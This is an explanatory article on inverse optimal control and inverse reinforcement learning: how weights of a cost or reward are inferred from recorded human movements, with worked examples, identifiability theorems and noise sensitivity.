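# What inverse optimal control of human movement teaches about inferring values from behavior

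## How a cost is inferred from recorded movement

Inverse optimal control is a family of methods for inferring, from recordings of a person's movements, what those movements minimize, such as effort, jerkiness, error at the target, or some mixture of these. Researchers in motor control, the study of how the nervous system moves the body, have applied it to reaching, grasping and walking. Researchers in artificial intelligence study the same problem under the name inverse reinforcement learning, and some have hoped it would let a machine learn what people value by watching what they do. Movement is good for testing such inferences because an experimenter can measure the body, fix the task and repeat the same trial many times.

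### Why researchers suppose that a cost exists

A person reaching for a cup of coffee can move their hand along any of infinitely many paths, as Almani, Lazzari and colleagues (2025) point out in *Embodied sensorimotor control*, a review of models of how the brain controls movement. Motor researchers call this redundancy. Posture is redundant too. *Optimization as Motion Selection Principle in Robot Action*, by Laumond and colleagues, gives the example of a humanoid robot with 30 joints that picks up a ball. Three numbers fix the position of the hand and 30 fix the posture, so many postures put the hand in the right place.

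People move in much the same way as one another and from one attempt to the next. In pointing and reaching, the finger follows a nearly straight path and its speed rises and falls in a bell-shaped curve. These features persist when the mass moved, the distance or the speed changes, according to studies cited by Berret and co-workers (2008) in *The Inactivation Principle*. Laumond's group analysed more than 1,500 walking trajectories from seven people and found that these paths were also highly stereotyped.

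The usual explanation for regularities in movement is that, of all the movements that would do the job, a person makes the one with the lowest cost. A cost function assigns this number to each possible movement. Regularity alone does not prove that people are minimising anything, and the idea has critics. Laumond and colleagues mention the neurophysiologist Karl Friston, who asked in 2011 whether optimal control theory helps to explain motor behavior or is "a misdirection", and who proposed a rival account called active inference. Inverse optimal control is a method for identifying the cost function, on the assumption that one exists.

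### The forward and the inverse problem

The forward problem runs from cost to movement. Given a cost function and a model of the body and the task, the researcher computes the best movement. Engineers call this optimal control. In most studies of human movement it has the form

minimise w₁C₁(s) + w₂C₂(s) + … + wₙCₙ(s)

over all movements s that obey the dynamics and the constraints.

Here s stands for the positions, velocities and commands at every instant of a movement. C₁ to Cₙ are the candidate costs, which the researcher lists before fitting anything. One candidate might be the squared joint torques (turning forces) added up over the movement, and another the squared joint accelerations. The weights w₁ to wₙ, each zero or larger, set how much each candidate counts.

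The dynamics model consists of the equations that link forces to motion. For an arm they usually read

τ = M(q)a + C(q, v) + G(q)

where q, v and a are the joint angles, velocities and accelerations and τ the joint torques. M describes how mass is spread along the limb, C collects the forces that arise because the joints turn together, and G is gravity. The constraints are the remaining facts of the task: where the hand starts, where it has to end up, and how far the joints can bend.

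In the inverse problem, the researcher starts with the recorded movement, keeps the same model of body and task, and looks for a cost function under which that movement is optimal. Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet (2024) note in *Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control* that the space of all possible cost functions is too large to search. Researchers therefore fix a list of candidates and estimate only their weights.

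A very small example shows the whole procedure. A person moves a hand some distance x toward a target at distance 1. Falling short has a cost, and so does moving, and the person picks the x that minimises

w(1 − x)² + r x²

where w is the weight on accuracy and r the weight on effort. The slope of this expression is −2w(1 − x) + 2rx. Setting it to zero gives the solution of the forward problem, x = w/(w + r). With equal weights the person stops halfway, and as w grows the hand gets closer to the target without quite arriving.

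Suppose a researcher sees the hand stop at 0.8 but does not know the weights. Rearranging the solution gives w/r = x/(1 − x) = 0.8/0.2 = 4. The natural reading is that accuracy matters four times as much to this person as effort.

Only the ratio of the weights can be inferred from the movement. Weights of 4 and 1 predict a stop at 0.8, and so do weights of 8 and 2, because multiplying the whole cost by a positive number doesn't change which movement has the lowest cost. Every method therefore needs a rule for setting the scale. Some researchers fix one weight at 1, and others make the weights add up to 1.

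### Fitting by repeated forward solution

The most direct way to find the weights is to guess them, compute what the person would have done under the guess, and compare. This is the bilevel method, so called because one optimisation runs inside another. Its steps are:

1. Choose a trial set of weights.
2. Solve the forward problem for those weights, which gives a predicted movement.
3. Measure the distance between the predicted movement and the recorded one.
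4. Adjust the weights and repeat until the distance stops shrinking.

In the small example, suppose r is fixed at 1. Setting w = 1 predicts a stop at 0.5, which is too short, and w = 9 predicts a stop at 0.9, which is too far. The search ends at w = 4, where the predicted stop matches the recorded one.

Inferring a cost takes much more work with a real arm. In *Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning*, Berret, Chiovetto and colleagues (2011) seated 20 people in front of a tall vertical bar, at 85% of arm's length from the shoulder. Each participant looked at the bar, closed their eyes and touched it quickly with a fingertip, 20 times from each of five starting postures, for a total of 2,000 movements. Nobody told them what height to touch, yet 18 of the 20 kept returning to preferred regions of the bar. The method is used to explain this regularity.

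Berret and colleagues modelled the arm as two rigid segments moving in a vertical plane and took eight candidate costs from earlier work, covering smoothness, torque, energy and neural effort. For each participant, they looked for one set of weights that would reproduce the average movements from all five postures. Testing one set of weights could take a few minutes. Because the computed movements were only approximate, their distance from the recorded ones did not change smoothly with the weights, so the researchers needed a search method that does not use slopes. The search converged in a few hundred iterations, and the whole analysis took roughly 10,000 forward solutions. The best fit combined two candidates, the mechanical work done by the joint torques and the squared joint acceleration, so people seemed to save energy and keep their joints moving smoothly.

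Two details of the procedure affect how far such a result can be trusted. The search guarantees only a local minimum, meaning a set of weights that no small change would improve. Berret's group therefore started it from several different guesses and got much the same answer each time. Researchers also have to choose how to measure the distance between two movements. The group used errors in hand position and path curvature, then repeated the fit with a measure that gives less weight to features that vary from trial to trial. Their conclusions held under both measures, although they describe the choice of a good one as an open question in motor control.

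### Fitting by optimality residuals

A researcher can avoid solving the forward problem by looking for weights that make the slope of the cost zero at the recorded movement. If the movement minimizes the true cost, the slope of that cost should be zero there, just as the ground is level at the bottom of a valley.

Constraints complicate the picture a little, because a cheaper movement may exist that the body cannot make. Write each equality constraint as a function g that equals zero when the movement obeys it. The condition for an optimum then becomes

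w₁∇C₁(s) + … + wₙ∇Cₙ(s) + λ₁∇g₁(s) + … + λₘ∇gₘ(s) = 0

where ∇ stands for the list of slopes, one for each number that describes the movement. The multipliers λ measure how strongly each constraint holds the movement back from something cheaper. Together with the requirement that the movement obey its constraints, this equation belongs to the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which are standard in optimisation theory. In the forward problem the weights are given and s is unknown. In the inverse problem the recording supplies s, and the unknown weights and multipliers appear only multiplied by numbers that the researcher can compute. Finding them is then a least-squares problem, of the same kind as fitting a straight line.

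The optimality-residual method has three steps:

1. Compute the slopes of every candidate cost and every constraint at the recorded movement.
2. Settle the scale of the weights, since setting all the unknowns to zero would satisfy the equation and explain nothing.
3. Choose the weights and multipliers that bring the left-hand side as close to zero as possible. Whatever remains is the residual.

For the hand that stops at 0.8, the slope is −0.4w + 1.6r. If r is fixed at 1, the slope is zero at w = 4, the value the bilevel search reached by trial and error.

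Johnson, Aghasadeghi and Bretl (2013), in *Inverse optimal control for deterministic continuous-time nonlinear systems*, developed a residual method for continuous-time movements and compared it with the bilevel method on simulated systems whose true weights they knew. On the simplest system, the bilevel method averaged 280 seconds and 129 forward solutions over 50 trials, while the residual method averaged 4 seconds and needed no forward solutions. The residual method's error in the recovered weights was below one part in a million, compared with about 0.07 for the bilevel method. The test conditions were ideal, because the recordings were flawless and the true cost was among the candidates. The method is fragile with real recordings. Bečanović and colleagues report that even very small measurement noise can completely change the recovered weights.

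The two methods agree when some set of weights explains the recording exactly, but otherwise they can give different weights. Suppose that the person stops at 0.8 on one trial and 0.7 on the next, and r is again 1. The bilevel method finds the prediction closest to both stops, 0.75, which gives w = 3. The residual method makes the two slopes jointly as small as possible, which gives w of about 2.85 and a predicted stop at 0.74. The difference is small in this example, but Dahmani, Bonnet and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient based Bilevel for Inverse Optimal Control, a Riemannian approach*, point out that real trajectories are never exactly optimal, because of noise and measurement error, so different fitting methods will return different weights. The optimality conditions can also hold at a maximum or a saddle point of the cost, so a movement can satisfy them without having the lowest cost.

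Much recent work tries to combine the speed of one approach with the robustness of the other. Bečanović and colleagues search for the weights and the predicted movement together, minimising the prediction's distance from the recording while requiring the prediction to satisfy the optimality conditions exactly. In a simulated reaching task with added noise, this cut the average computing time from 8.2 seconds to 0.55 seconds. Dahmani and colleagues use geometry to steer the search. On recordings of real arm movements, they matched or improved on the accuracy of the bilevel method in about a quarter of the time. Such savings matter because a bilevel fit can take several days, according to *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

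Faster fitting still requires as much input from the researcher. Both methods need the recording, the dynamics model, the constraints, the candidate costs and a rule for the scale. The bilevel method also needs a reliable solver for the forward problem and a measure of distance. The residual method instead needs costs with well-defined slopes, and the commands as well as the positions. Johnson and colleagues assume perfect observations of both, but cameras record only positions. For an arm, the researcher has to calculate the torques from the motion and the equations above, using estimates of each segment's mass and length.

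### The same problem in artificial intelligence

Long before anyone applied inverse questions to reaching, the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked which quadratic cost a given linear controller minimises. In artificial intelligence, the problem goes back to Stuart Russell's conference paper *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998). According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Russell suggested that solving it could supply computational models of human and animal behavior, which are difficult to specify by hand.

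Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, formalized the problem using Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves through a sequence of states, chooses an action in each, and receives a reward that depends on its state or action. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for the policy that earns the most reward over time. Ng and Russell started from observed, optimal behavior and tried to infer the reward.

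Each part of the arm problem has a counterpart here. The state is the arm's position and velocity, the action is the torque, the rule for moving between states is the dynamics model, and the reward is the cost with its sign reversed. Ng and Russell had in mind both apprenticeship, in which a machine learns a skill from an expert, and finding out what reward a natural system is optimising, which is also the aim of motor researchers. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) refer readers to the introduction of Ng and Russell's paper for examples such as bee foraging and birdsong. Two of their three algorithms require the agent's entire policy, but the third needs only a finite set of observed trajectories, which is closer to what anyone can record.

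The two fields now share data as well as mathematics. Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied an inverse reinforcement learning method to recordings from Berret's bar-touching task. Their model gives a movement s with total weighted cost C(s) a probability proportional to e^(−C(s)), so low-cost movements are likely, high-cost movements are rare, and a recorded movement need not be exactly optimal. They then choose the weights that make the recorded movements as probable as possible compared with a set of computed alternatives. The assumed link from reward to behavior is called the behavioral model, and this one is a form of noisy optimisation.

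This looked like a way to learn human values because people often cannot say exactly what they want, but they act on it all the time. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) give the example of driving. It is hard to write down how a driver's various concerns trade off against one another, yet a good driver makes those trade-offs on every trip. Abbeel and Ng modeled the driver's reward as a weighted sum of known features, just as a movement's cost can be modeled as a weighted sum of candidate costs.

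A reward should also generalize better than a policy. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains that even a slight change in the environment may make a learned policy useless, while the reward behind it can stay the same. If a load doubles the cost of effort for the hand that stops at 0.8, someone who has learned only the rule "stop at 0.8" will predict 0.8 again, while someone who has learned that w/r was 4 can work out that it is now 2 and predict a stop at about 0.67. An AI system acting for people in situations nobody has demonstrated would need to make the second kind of prediction.

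Abbeel and Ng proved that their algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert, judged by the expert's own reward, even though it may never recover that reward. This is enough for copying a skill such as driving, but not for learning values, where the aim is to find the reward itself.

### The inference as an argument

An observer might see a person's hand stop at 0.8 and conclude that the person cares four times as much about accuracy as about effort, and will in other tasks too. This conclusion depends on five premises.

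1. One cost fits. Apart from its scale, no other cost would have produced the same movement.
2. That cost is among the candidates. The person minimises some weighted sum of the terms that the researcher listed, here squared error and squared distance moved. In studies of walking, too, the terms are hypothetical and someone has to choose them, as *A Robustness Analysis of Inverse Optimal Control of Bipedal Walking* (2021) notes.
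3. The model of the body and the task is correct. The target is at distance 1, the person knows that it is, and the hand goes where the person sends it. For a real body the model is always a simplification.
4. The person optimises as assumed, whether that means exactly, as in most work on movement, or with a particular kind of noise.
5. The cost holds elsewhere. The weights that governed this reach will also govern the next one, with another load, another target or another purpose.

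If the first four are true, the fitted weights describe what the person was minimising during the recording. Applying those weights to a movement or choice that nobody has recorded yet requires the fifth.

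## Different costs that produce exactly the same movement

From the hand that stops at 0.8, a researcher can infer the ratio of the two weights, leaving only the scale of the cost unknown. In richer problems, much more can remain unknown. Costs are equivalent if they predict exactly the same behavior in the situations considered, so even perfect recordings from those situations can't distinguish them. We can isolate this problem by assuming that the recordings are perfect and the other premises hold. In real data, noise also hides the difference between costs that are similar but not equivalent.

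### Changes to a cost that leave the movement alone

The simplest way to change a cost without changing the movement it produces is to rescale it, and the rescaling can be more than multiplication by a constant. Terekhov and Zatsiorsky (2011) point out in *Analytical and numerical analysis of inverse optimization problems* that any strictly increasing function of a cost has its minimum in the same place as the cost itself. For example, the same grip minimizes both the sum of squared finger forces and its square root, under any constraints.

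A researcher can also add to the cost function any term that has the same value for every movement that does the task, without changing the predicted movement. For example, lifting a cup from a table to a shelf takes the same net work against gravity along every path, because that work depends only on the cup's weight and the shelf's height above the table. Someone who hates this work and someone who doesn't mind it will lift the cup the same way if both have to lift it and their other costs are the same.

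The last kind of change reweights parts of the cost that do not interact. Suppose a person reaches for one target with the left hand and another with the right, and neither arm disturbs the other. The total cost is α times the left arm's cost plus β times the right arm's cost. For any positive α and β, the best plan is to minimize each arm's cost separately. An observer can therefore infer from the recording how the person trades smoothness against effort within each arm, but not how much the left arm's effort counts relative to the right arm's.

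### Kalman's inverse problem

Kalman's question, from 1964, was about linear systems with quadratic costs. In such a system the state x, a list of positions and velocities, changes at the rate

ẋ = Ax + Bu

where u is the list of commands, A describes how the state changes without them and B how they act on it. The cost of a movement is the integral over time of xᵀQx + uᵀRu. The matrix Q sets a price on being in each state, and R sets a price on commands. For an unlimited time horizon, the best strategy is a fixed feedback law u = Kx, which computes the command from the current state.

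Li, Yao and Hu (2018), in *Continuous-Time Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control Problem*, divide Kalman's problem into two questions. The first is whether, given A and B, a feedback law K that brings the system to rest is optimal for some cost of this form. The second is, if so, which Q and R make it optimal. Kalman studied the case of a single command with R fixed, and others extended his results to several commands.

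A mass on a line is enough to show both questions at work. Let x now be the mass's distance from a target, v its velocity and u the force on it, with x'' = u. The person wants to bring the mass to rest at the target and minimises the integral of

x² + v² + 2c x v + u²

where c is some number between −1 and 1. To solve the forward problem, write the lowest total cost achievable from position x and velocity v as px² + 2qxv + rv². The best force at each moment is then u = −(qx + rv), and the conditions for an optimum become three equations:

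- q² = 1
- r² = 1 + 2q
- p = qr − c

So q = 1, r = √3 and p = √3 − c. The best force is u = −x − √3 v for every c in the range, including 0 and 0.5, because c appears only in p, and the force does not depend on p.

The best movement stays the same because 2c x v is the rate of change of c x², so its total over any movement from x₀ to the target is −c x₀². For movements that start at rest from x₀ = 1, raising c from 0 to 0.5 lowers the minimum cost from about 1.73 to 1.23, and it lowers the cost of every other movement that ends at the target by the same 0.5.

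The two costs suggest different preferences. The product x v is positive when the mass moves away from the target and negative when it approaches, so with c = 0.5 the person seems to dislike moving away and to enjoy approaching. With c = 0 the person seems indifferent to both.

Both of Kalman's questions can be answered easily and in full for this mass. If the weights on x² and v² are a and b instead of 1 and 1, the best force is u = −k₁x − k₂v, with k₁ = √a and k₂ = √(b + 2√a). A researcher who has measured k₁ and k₂ can solve for a = k₁² and b = k₂² − 2k₁, so the recording determines both weights relative to the weight on force, but it does not determine c. Since b cannot be negative, only laws with k₂² ≥ 2k₁ are optimal for any such cost. The law u = −x − v, for example, has too little damping to minimise any cost of this form.

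That last result depends on restricting the form of the cost. Kreindler and Jameson (1972) showed that every linear feedback law is optimal for some quadratic cost if the cost may include products of states and commands. For example, if the law is u = −x − v, the cost (u + x + v)² is zero whenever the person follows the law and positive otherwise. A cost built this way only restates the behavior, so finding one is no evidence that the person was minimising anything.

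Casti (1974) later derived equations for all the costs that share an optimal feedback law under fixed dynamics, in *A Note on the General Inverse Problem of Optimal Control Theory*. In the linear-quadratic case, only one Q satisfies these equations if B is square and invertible, meaning there are as many independent commands as state variables. Otherwise several Qs do. A limb driven by torques never meets the condition for a unique Q, because its state includes a position and a velocity for each joint but there is only one torque per joint.

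Zhang and Ringh (2023), in *Inverse optimal control for averaged cost per stage linear quadratic regulators*, give necessary and sufficient conditions for a system that moves in discrete steps and minimises its average cost per step. One of their examples is a discrete version of the mass, in which the next position is x + v. The true cost penalises x² and the squared command, but not speed. Adding α(v² + 2xv) to it leaves the feedback law unchanged for small positive α, because the added term is α times the change in squared position from one step to the next, and these changes cancel over a long run. A researcher could therefore wrongly conclude that the person dislikes speed.

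A fixed deadline helps identify the cost. *Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2018) proves that, in a problem with n state variables and N time steps, the feedback laws used at successive steps determine the cost matrix Q if N is at least n + 2.

A deadline T makes these costs distinguishable because the mass may not have reached the target by then, so the term 2c x v adds c x(T)², which differs between movements. The ambiguity returns if the researcher doesn't know what cost the person assigns to the final state. For example, a running cost of x² + v² − xv + u² with a final cost of 0.5x(T)² gives the same total, apart from a constant, as a running cost of x² + v² + u² with no final cost.

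The weights on the commands, R, can be ambiguous too. *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies how to recover R, which most earlier work assumed. If the researcher knows Q and the weight on the final state, R is unique exactly when the rows of the feedback matrix are linearly independent over the movement. This requires each command to have an effect that the others cannot duplicate.

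### Reward shaping and the limits of inverse reinforcement learning

In AI, the counterpart of the term 2c x v is called potential-based reward shaping. Programmers often give a learning system extra rewards along the way, such as points for getting nearer to a goal, and they want to do so without changing which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to do this safely. Choose any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and add to the reward for moving from state s to state s′ the amount

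F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the factor by which the agent discounts rewards for each step of delay. Over a whole sequence of states, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the discounted total comes to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. No choice of actions can change that amount, so the best policies stay the best. They also proved a converse: an extra reward of any other form will change the best policy in some environment.

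For the mass on a line, we can take γ = 1 and Φ = −c x². Over a very short time dt, the position changes by v dt, so Φ(s′) − Φ(s) is −2c x v dt, which is the cross term written as a reward. Zhang and Ringh's extra term is also a potential difference.

Inverse reinforcement learning has a more basic ambiguity. If the reward is zero everywhere, all policies earn the same total and are therefore optimal, so a zero reward can explain any behavior. The same is true if a shaping term is added to the zero reward, though the result can look like an elaborate set of preferences. Ng and Russell treated this degeneracy as a key issue in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They described the full set of rewards that make an observed policy optimal, then proposed choosing the one that separates that policy most clearly from worse ones. This excludes the zero reward, but the choice is a heuristic,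 because a person may well have only a slight preference for what they did.

How much of the reward remains undetermined depends on the assumed model of behavior. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) worked out this ambiguity for three common models. In the simplest, the agent always takes an action with the highest value, meaning the highest expected total future reward. Behavior then shows only which actions are best. A person who always takes the stairs might find the lift slightly worse or unbearable. Behavior determines neither the scale of the reward nor the exact differences in value between actions, though the agent's other choices limit those differences.

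A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses better actions more often. It picks action a in state s with a probability proportional to e^(βV(s, a)), where V is the value of the action and β sets how consistent the agent is. Here the frequencies carry information about the gaps, since

V(s, a) − V(s, b) = (1/β) ln [P(a | s) / P(b | s)]

If β is 1 and the agent picks a three times as often as b, the values differ by ln 3, or about 1.1. A researcher who knows β can therefore determine the scale of the reward from noisy choices, which isn't possible from perfect ones. But subtracting the same number Φ(s) from the value of every action in a state doesn't change the frequencies, and the reward that produces these new values is the old one plus the shaping term, so the choices still fit any potential Φ.

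The third model, maximal causal entropy, describes an agent that collects reward while keeping its choices as random as it can. It has the same ambiguity as the Boltzmann model.

Skalse and Abate also let the reward depend on the state that an action leads to, which earlier analyses had not done. This reveals another kind of equivalence, between rewards with the same average. Suppose an action leads to state A or state B with equal chance. Rewards of 1 for A and 1 for B have the same average as rewards of 2 for A and 0 for B, so an agent that maximises expected reward behaves identically under both. If the chance of reaching A rises to 0.9, the averages become 1 and 1.8, and the agent may act differently under the two rewards.

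### What a second constraint adds

Motor researchers have a theorem about when a cost function is unique, and the standard illustration is finger pressing. Terekhov and Zatsiorsky imagine a person who presses with four fingers so that the forces add up to a target, always dividing the total in the same proportions, such as 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent. If aᵢ is the share of finger i and Fᵢ is its force, the person might be minimising the sum of Fᵢ²/aᵢ, the sum of Fᵢ³/aᵢ², or infinitely many other cost functions.

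When the only constraint is on the total force, the finger forces are optimal if the slope of the cost is the same for every finger. Otherwise, shifting a little force from one finger to another would lower the cost. At a total of 10 newtons, the slopes of the quadratic cost are all 20 and those of the cubic cost are all 300, so the same forces are optimal under both costs. This also holds at every other total. The case is plausible, since Terekhov and Zatsiorsky cite an experiment in which people held an object upright and their finger forces grew roughly in proportion to its weight, with little change in each finger's share.

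Suppose three equally strong, evenly spaced fingers press with a total force of 12 newtons. If no turning effect is required, minimising the sum of squared forces and minimising the sum of cubed forces both predict 4 newtons per finger. The predictions differ when the task also requires a turning effect, so that one outer finger has to press 4 newtons harder than the other. The quadratic cost then predicts forces of 6, 4 and 2 newtons, and the cubic cost predicts about 5.84, 4.33 and 1.84 newtons.

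When the total force and the turning effect are both fixed, the slope of the cost for the middle finger must be the average of the slopes for the outer two. If a cost satisfies this rule for every combination of total force and turning effect, it will stop doing so if its slopes are transformed nonlinearly. Averages are preserved only by multiplying all the slopes by the same number or adding the same number to each.

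The general theorem covers costs that are additive, meaning that they are a sum f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ) with one term per variable, under k linear constraints Cx = b. Terekhov and Zatsiorsky give four conditions:

1. Both of the costs under comparison are additive.
2. The optimal solutions form a smooth surface with k dimensions, so the experimenter has varied all k constraint values independently.
3. There are at least two constraints.
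4. The constraints do not split the variables into groups that can be solved separately.

If two nonlinear costs J₁ and J₂ then both satisfy the conditions for an optimum at every point of the surface, they are related by

J₁(x) = rJ₂(x) + qᵀCx + constant

where r is a non-zero number and q is any list of k numbers. The factor r is the familiar scale. The term qᵀCx equals qᵀb, which the task fixes in advance, so it belongs with the work of lifting the cup. Removing this last ambiguity takes data from tasks with different constraint matrices, in which the fingers have to meet a different combination of requirements.

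Terekhov and Zatsiorsky tested the theorem on simulated data generated from a known cost function of three variables. They used 121 solutions under two constraints, plus four under another constraint to determine the linear terms. They fitted the cost twice, once with polynomials and once with exponentials. The two formulas looked very different from each other and from the true one, but all three curves nearly coincided within the range of the data and diverged outside it. The theorem makes the cost function unique over the range the experiment covered, but different formulas can describe it there.

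The same simulations show what happens when a condition fails. With a single constraint, the researchers built a cost very different from the original whose solutions differed from the original's by less than 1% of the data's standard deviation. A nested fitting method, given data from the new cost, returned a cost close to the original. When the constraints fixed x₂ and the total of x₁ and x₃, the cost term for x₂ could be anything. Their optimality-residual method broke down in both cases because its equations had no unique solution, which is more useful to a researcher than getting a wrong answer without warning.

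Additivity is harder to check. Terekhov and Zatsiorsky constructed infinitely many non-additive costs that fit the same data, though all of them needed a peculiar structure. They argue that if an additive cost explains data that meet the other conditions, the true cost is probably additive too. This argument rests on plausibility, and it is reasonable for fingers.

Experimenters can meet the remaining conditions by asking people to produce many combinations of total force and turning effect, both at the same time. According to *Movements that are Both Variable and Optimal*, researchers have applied the method successfully to such four-finger tasks, and the computed costs predicted performance better than a set of traditional guesses. Parsa, Ambike and colleagues (2016), in *Analytical Inverse Optimization in Two-Hand Prehensile Tasks*, applied it to objects held with two hands. The constraints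 in these tasks are linear, but the equations of a moving arm are not, so the theorem's guarantee does not extend to a reach or a step.

### Watching the same person in several tasks

Varying the constraints on a grip is one example of a wider strategy of observing the same person on different tasks. Amin, Jiang and Singh analysed this strategy for Markov decision processes in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). In their setting, a person has an intrinsic reward θ that is the same in every task, and each task adds its own known reward R. For a driver, R might reward getting into a parking space, while θ covers things like courtesy to pedestrians. The person always does what is best for θ + R.

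A single task is not enough to identify θ. But two intrinsic rewards that depend only on the state lead to the same behavior across all possible tasks if and only if they differ by a constant. The scale is also fixed, because the known task reward provides a unit of measurement.

An observer who can design the tasks can find θ with a short procedure. The observer picks one state as a reference and defines its reward as zero. In every other state, the person can either stay forever or move permanently to the reference state. If the person stays, θ + R in that state must be at least zero. The observer then changes R and watches again, halving the range of possible values for θ each time. If θ lies between −1 and 1, ten demonstrations narrow it to an interval about 0.002 wide. The number of demonstrations grows only with the logarithm of the precision required and does not depend on the number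 of states, because each demonstration shows the person's choice in all of them.

An observer who cannot choose the tasks has no such guarantee, since the same task might come up every day. Amin and colleagues therefore aimed instead to limit how often a machine acting for the person makes a significant mistake. Their algorithm keeps a set of rewards that are still possible, acts on the one at its center, and discards part of the set each time the person corrects the machine. With d unknown numbers in the reward and a tolerance of ε, it makes at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) mistakes for any sequence of tasks. They proved that no algorithm can guarantee fewer than about d log(1/ε).

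Changing the dynamics can also help. Skalse and Abate credit Haoyang Cao and co-workers with showing, in 2021, that combining observations from several environments reduces the ambiguity for maximum-entropy agents. Both approaches assume that the person has the same reward in every task, and Amin and colleagues also assume that the person acts optimally in each. Observing more tasks therefore solves the uniqueness problem by relying more heavily on these assumptions.

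### When the ambiguity matters

As long as the task and the dynamics stay the same, equivalent costs all predict the next movement correctly, and a robot copying the person could use whichever is easiest to compute. Amin and colleagues note that if one task repeats forever, a machine can simply imitate the first demonstration.

New choices can make a cost term affect behavior when it didn't before. The work of lifting a cup had no influence while the shelf was fixed, but a person's choice between a high shelf and a low one reveals how much they mind that work. Similarly, the separate weights on the two arms don't change how each arm reaches on its own, but they matter when the arms share a load. Suppose effort is squared force and the hands together have to supply 10 newtons. With equal weights, each hand supplies 5. If the left arm's effort counts four times as much, the left supplies 2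 and the right 8.

Making the mass on a line heavier changes the best movement, but the change is the same for c = 0 and c = 0.5, because velocity is still the rate of change of position. Suppose instead that the mass sits on a surface that carries it away from the target at a speed of 0.5x, and that v is its velocity relative to the surface. Position then changes at the rate v + 0.5x, so 2c x v equals the rate of change of c x² minus c x². The extra term, −c x², lowers the penalty for being far from the target. The best control law becomes roughly u = −2.30x − 2.37v for c = 0 and u = −1.98x − 2.23v for c = 0.5.

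A researcher who had recorded movement only on the still surface could not tell which of these laws the person would use, and a fitting program that reported c = 0 would only be returning its default value. A recording on the moving surface would show which law the person uses. Without one, it is safer to compute the prediction from every cost that fits the old data and rely on the predictions only where they agree.

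## Costs too similar to tell apart in noisy data

Perfect recordings can distinguish any two costs that predict different movements. But real recordings are noisy, because cameras measure positions imperfectly and people never make exactly the same movement twice. If the best movements under two costs differ by less than this noise, the recording gives almost no grounds for choosing between them. A weight is practically identifiable if data of realistic quality and quantity can determine it, which is a stricter requirement than identifiability from perfect data.

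### How similar predictions magnify an error

Suppose a person's cost mixes two terms of equal curvature, meaning that both rise at the same rate as the hand moves away from their lowest points. The lowest points are at 0.80 and 0.82, and the person minimises

w(x − 0.80)² + (1 − w)(x − 0.82)²

where w lies between 0 and 1. The best stopping point is x = 0.82 − 0.02w, so a researcher infers w = (0.82 − x)/0.02. A hand that stops at 0.81 gives w = 0.5. If the camera reads 0.80 instead, the researcher infers w = 1 and concludes that the person cares nothing about the other term. A measurement error of 0.01 has shifted the weight by half its range.

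If the lowest points are instead at 0.2 and 0.9, the best stopping point is x = 0.9 − 0.7w, and the same error shifts the weight by 0.01/0.7, or about 1.4 percent of its range.

Averaging over repeated trials divides random error by the square root of the number of trials. The close pair of terms magnifies errors 35 times as much as the distant pair, so 35², or 1,225, trials with the close pair determine w only as precisely as one trial with the distant pair. Averaging doesn't reduce an error that recurs on every trial, such as one from a misplaced marker.

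Costs that researchers actually use can be this similar. Suppose a hand moves along a straight line, starting and finishing at rest. If it minimises squared acceleration, the fraction of the distance covered after a fraction t of the time is 3t² − 2t³. If it minimises squared jerk, the rate of change of acceleration, the fraction is 2.5t² − 2.5t⁴ + t⁵. The two positions never differ by more than 0.9 percent of the distance, or 2.7 millimetres in a 30-centimetre reach. If the researcher also requires the jerk-minimising hand to start and finish with zero acceleration, the gap grows to about 16 millimetres. The conditions the researcher sets at the start and finish can therefore affect the predicted positions more than the choice between the two costs does.

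With many terms, similar costs are harder to spot. Yu, Ni and Jiang (2026), in *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse LQR with Unknown Dynamics*, define an index that detects them in linear systems with quadratic costs. The index, c, is the smallest disturbance to the conditions for an optimum that a change of fixed size in the cost can cause, excluding changes that only rescale it. If c is zero, the observed behavior is also optimal under a cost that is not just a rescaled version of the original. If c is small but positive, the cost is unique in theory but hard to find in practice.

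In the example with one weight, changing w by an amount Δ changes the slope of the cost by 0.04Δ for the close pair and by 1.4Δ for the distant pair, so the corresponding indices are 0.04 and 1.4. Yu and colleagues prove that the error in the recovered cost is at most

2e/(c − δ)

where δ is the error that noise introduces into the equations for the cost, and e is the amount by which the true cost then fails to satisfy them. As δ approaches c, the bound grows without limit. A researcher can estimate c from the recordings themselves and so get a warning before interpreting the weights.

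### A simulated reach with known weights

In a simulation the true weights are known, so researchers can check whether a method finds them. Bečanović and colleagues used one to test the method described earlier, which searches for the weights and the predicted movement together. Their simulated arm had two joints and two segments, and each segment was a metre long and weighed a kilogram. The arm started almost straight down and reached for a point in front of the body in 1.2 seconds. The cost was a weighted sum of five terms from the work of Berret's group: joint velocity, joint torque, hand velocity, joint jerk and change in torque.

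The researchers computed the best movement for a known set of weights and added random noise to the joint angles. They used 11 noise levels between 0.1 and 10 degrees and let the level differ between the joints. They then fitted the weights to a single noisy movement, starting each search from random weights.

The error in the recovered movement grew in proportion to the noise, but the recovered movement stayed close to the true one even when the noise was heavy. The recovered weights were also close to the true ones at most noise levels, but at some levels they were not, even though the movement still matched well. Bečanović and colleagues attribute this to correlated costs, such as joint velocity and joint jerk. For some weights, changing them barely changes the best movement, but that small change can fit the noise slightly better, so the search ends at the wrong weights. They compare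 this to overfitting in machine learning and suggest fitting several movements at once.
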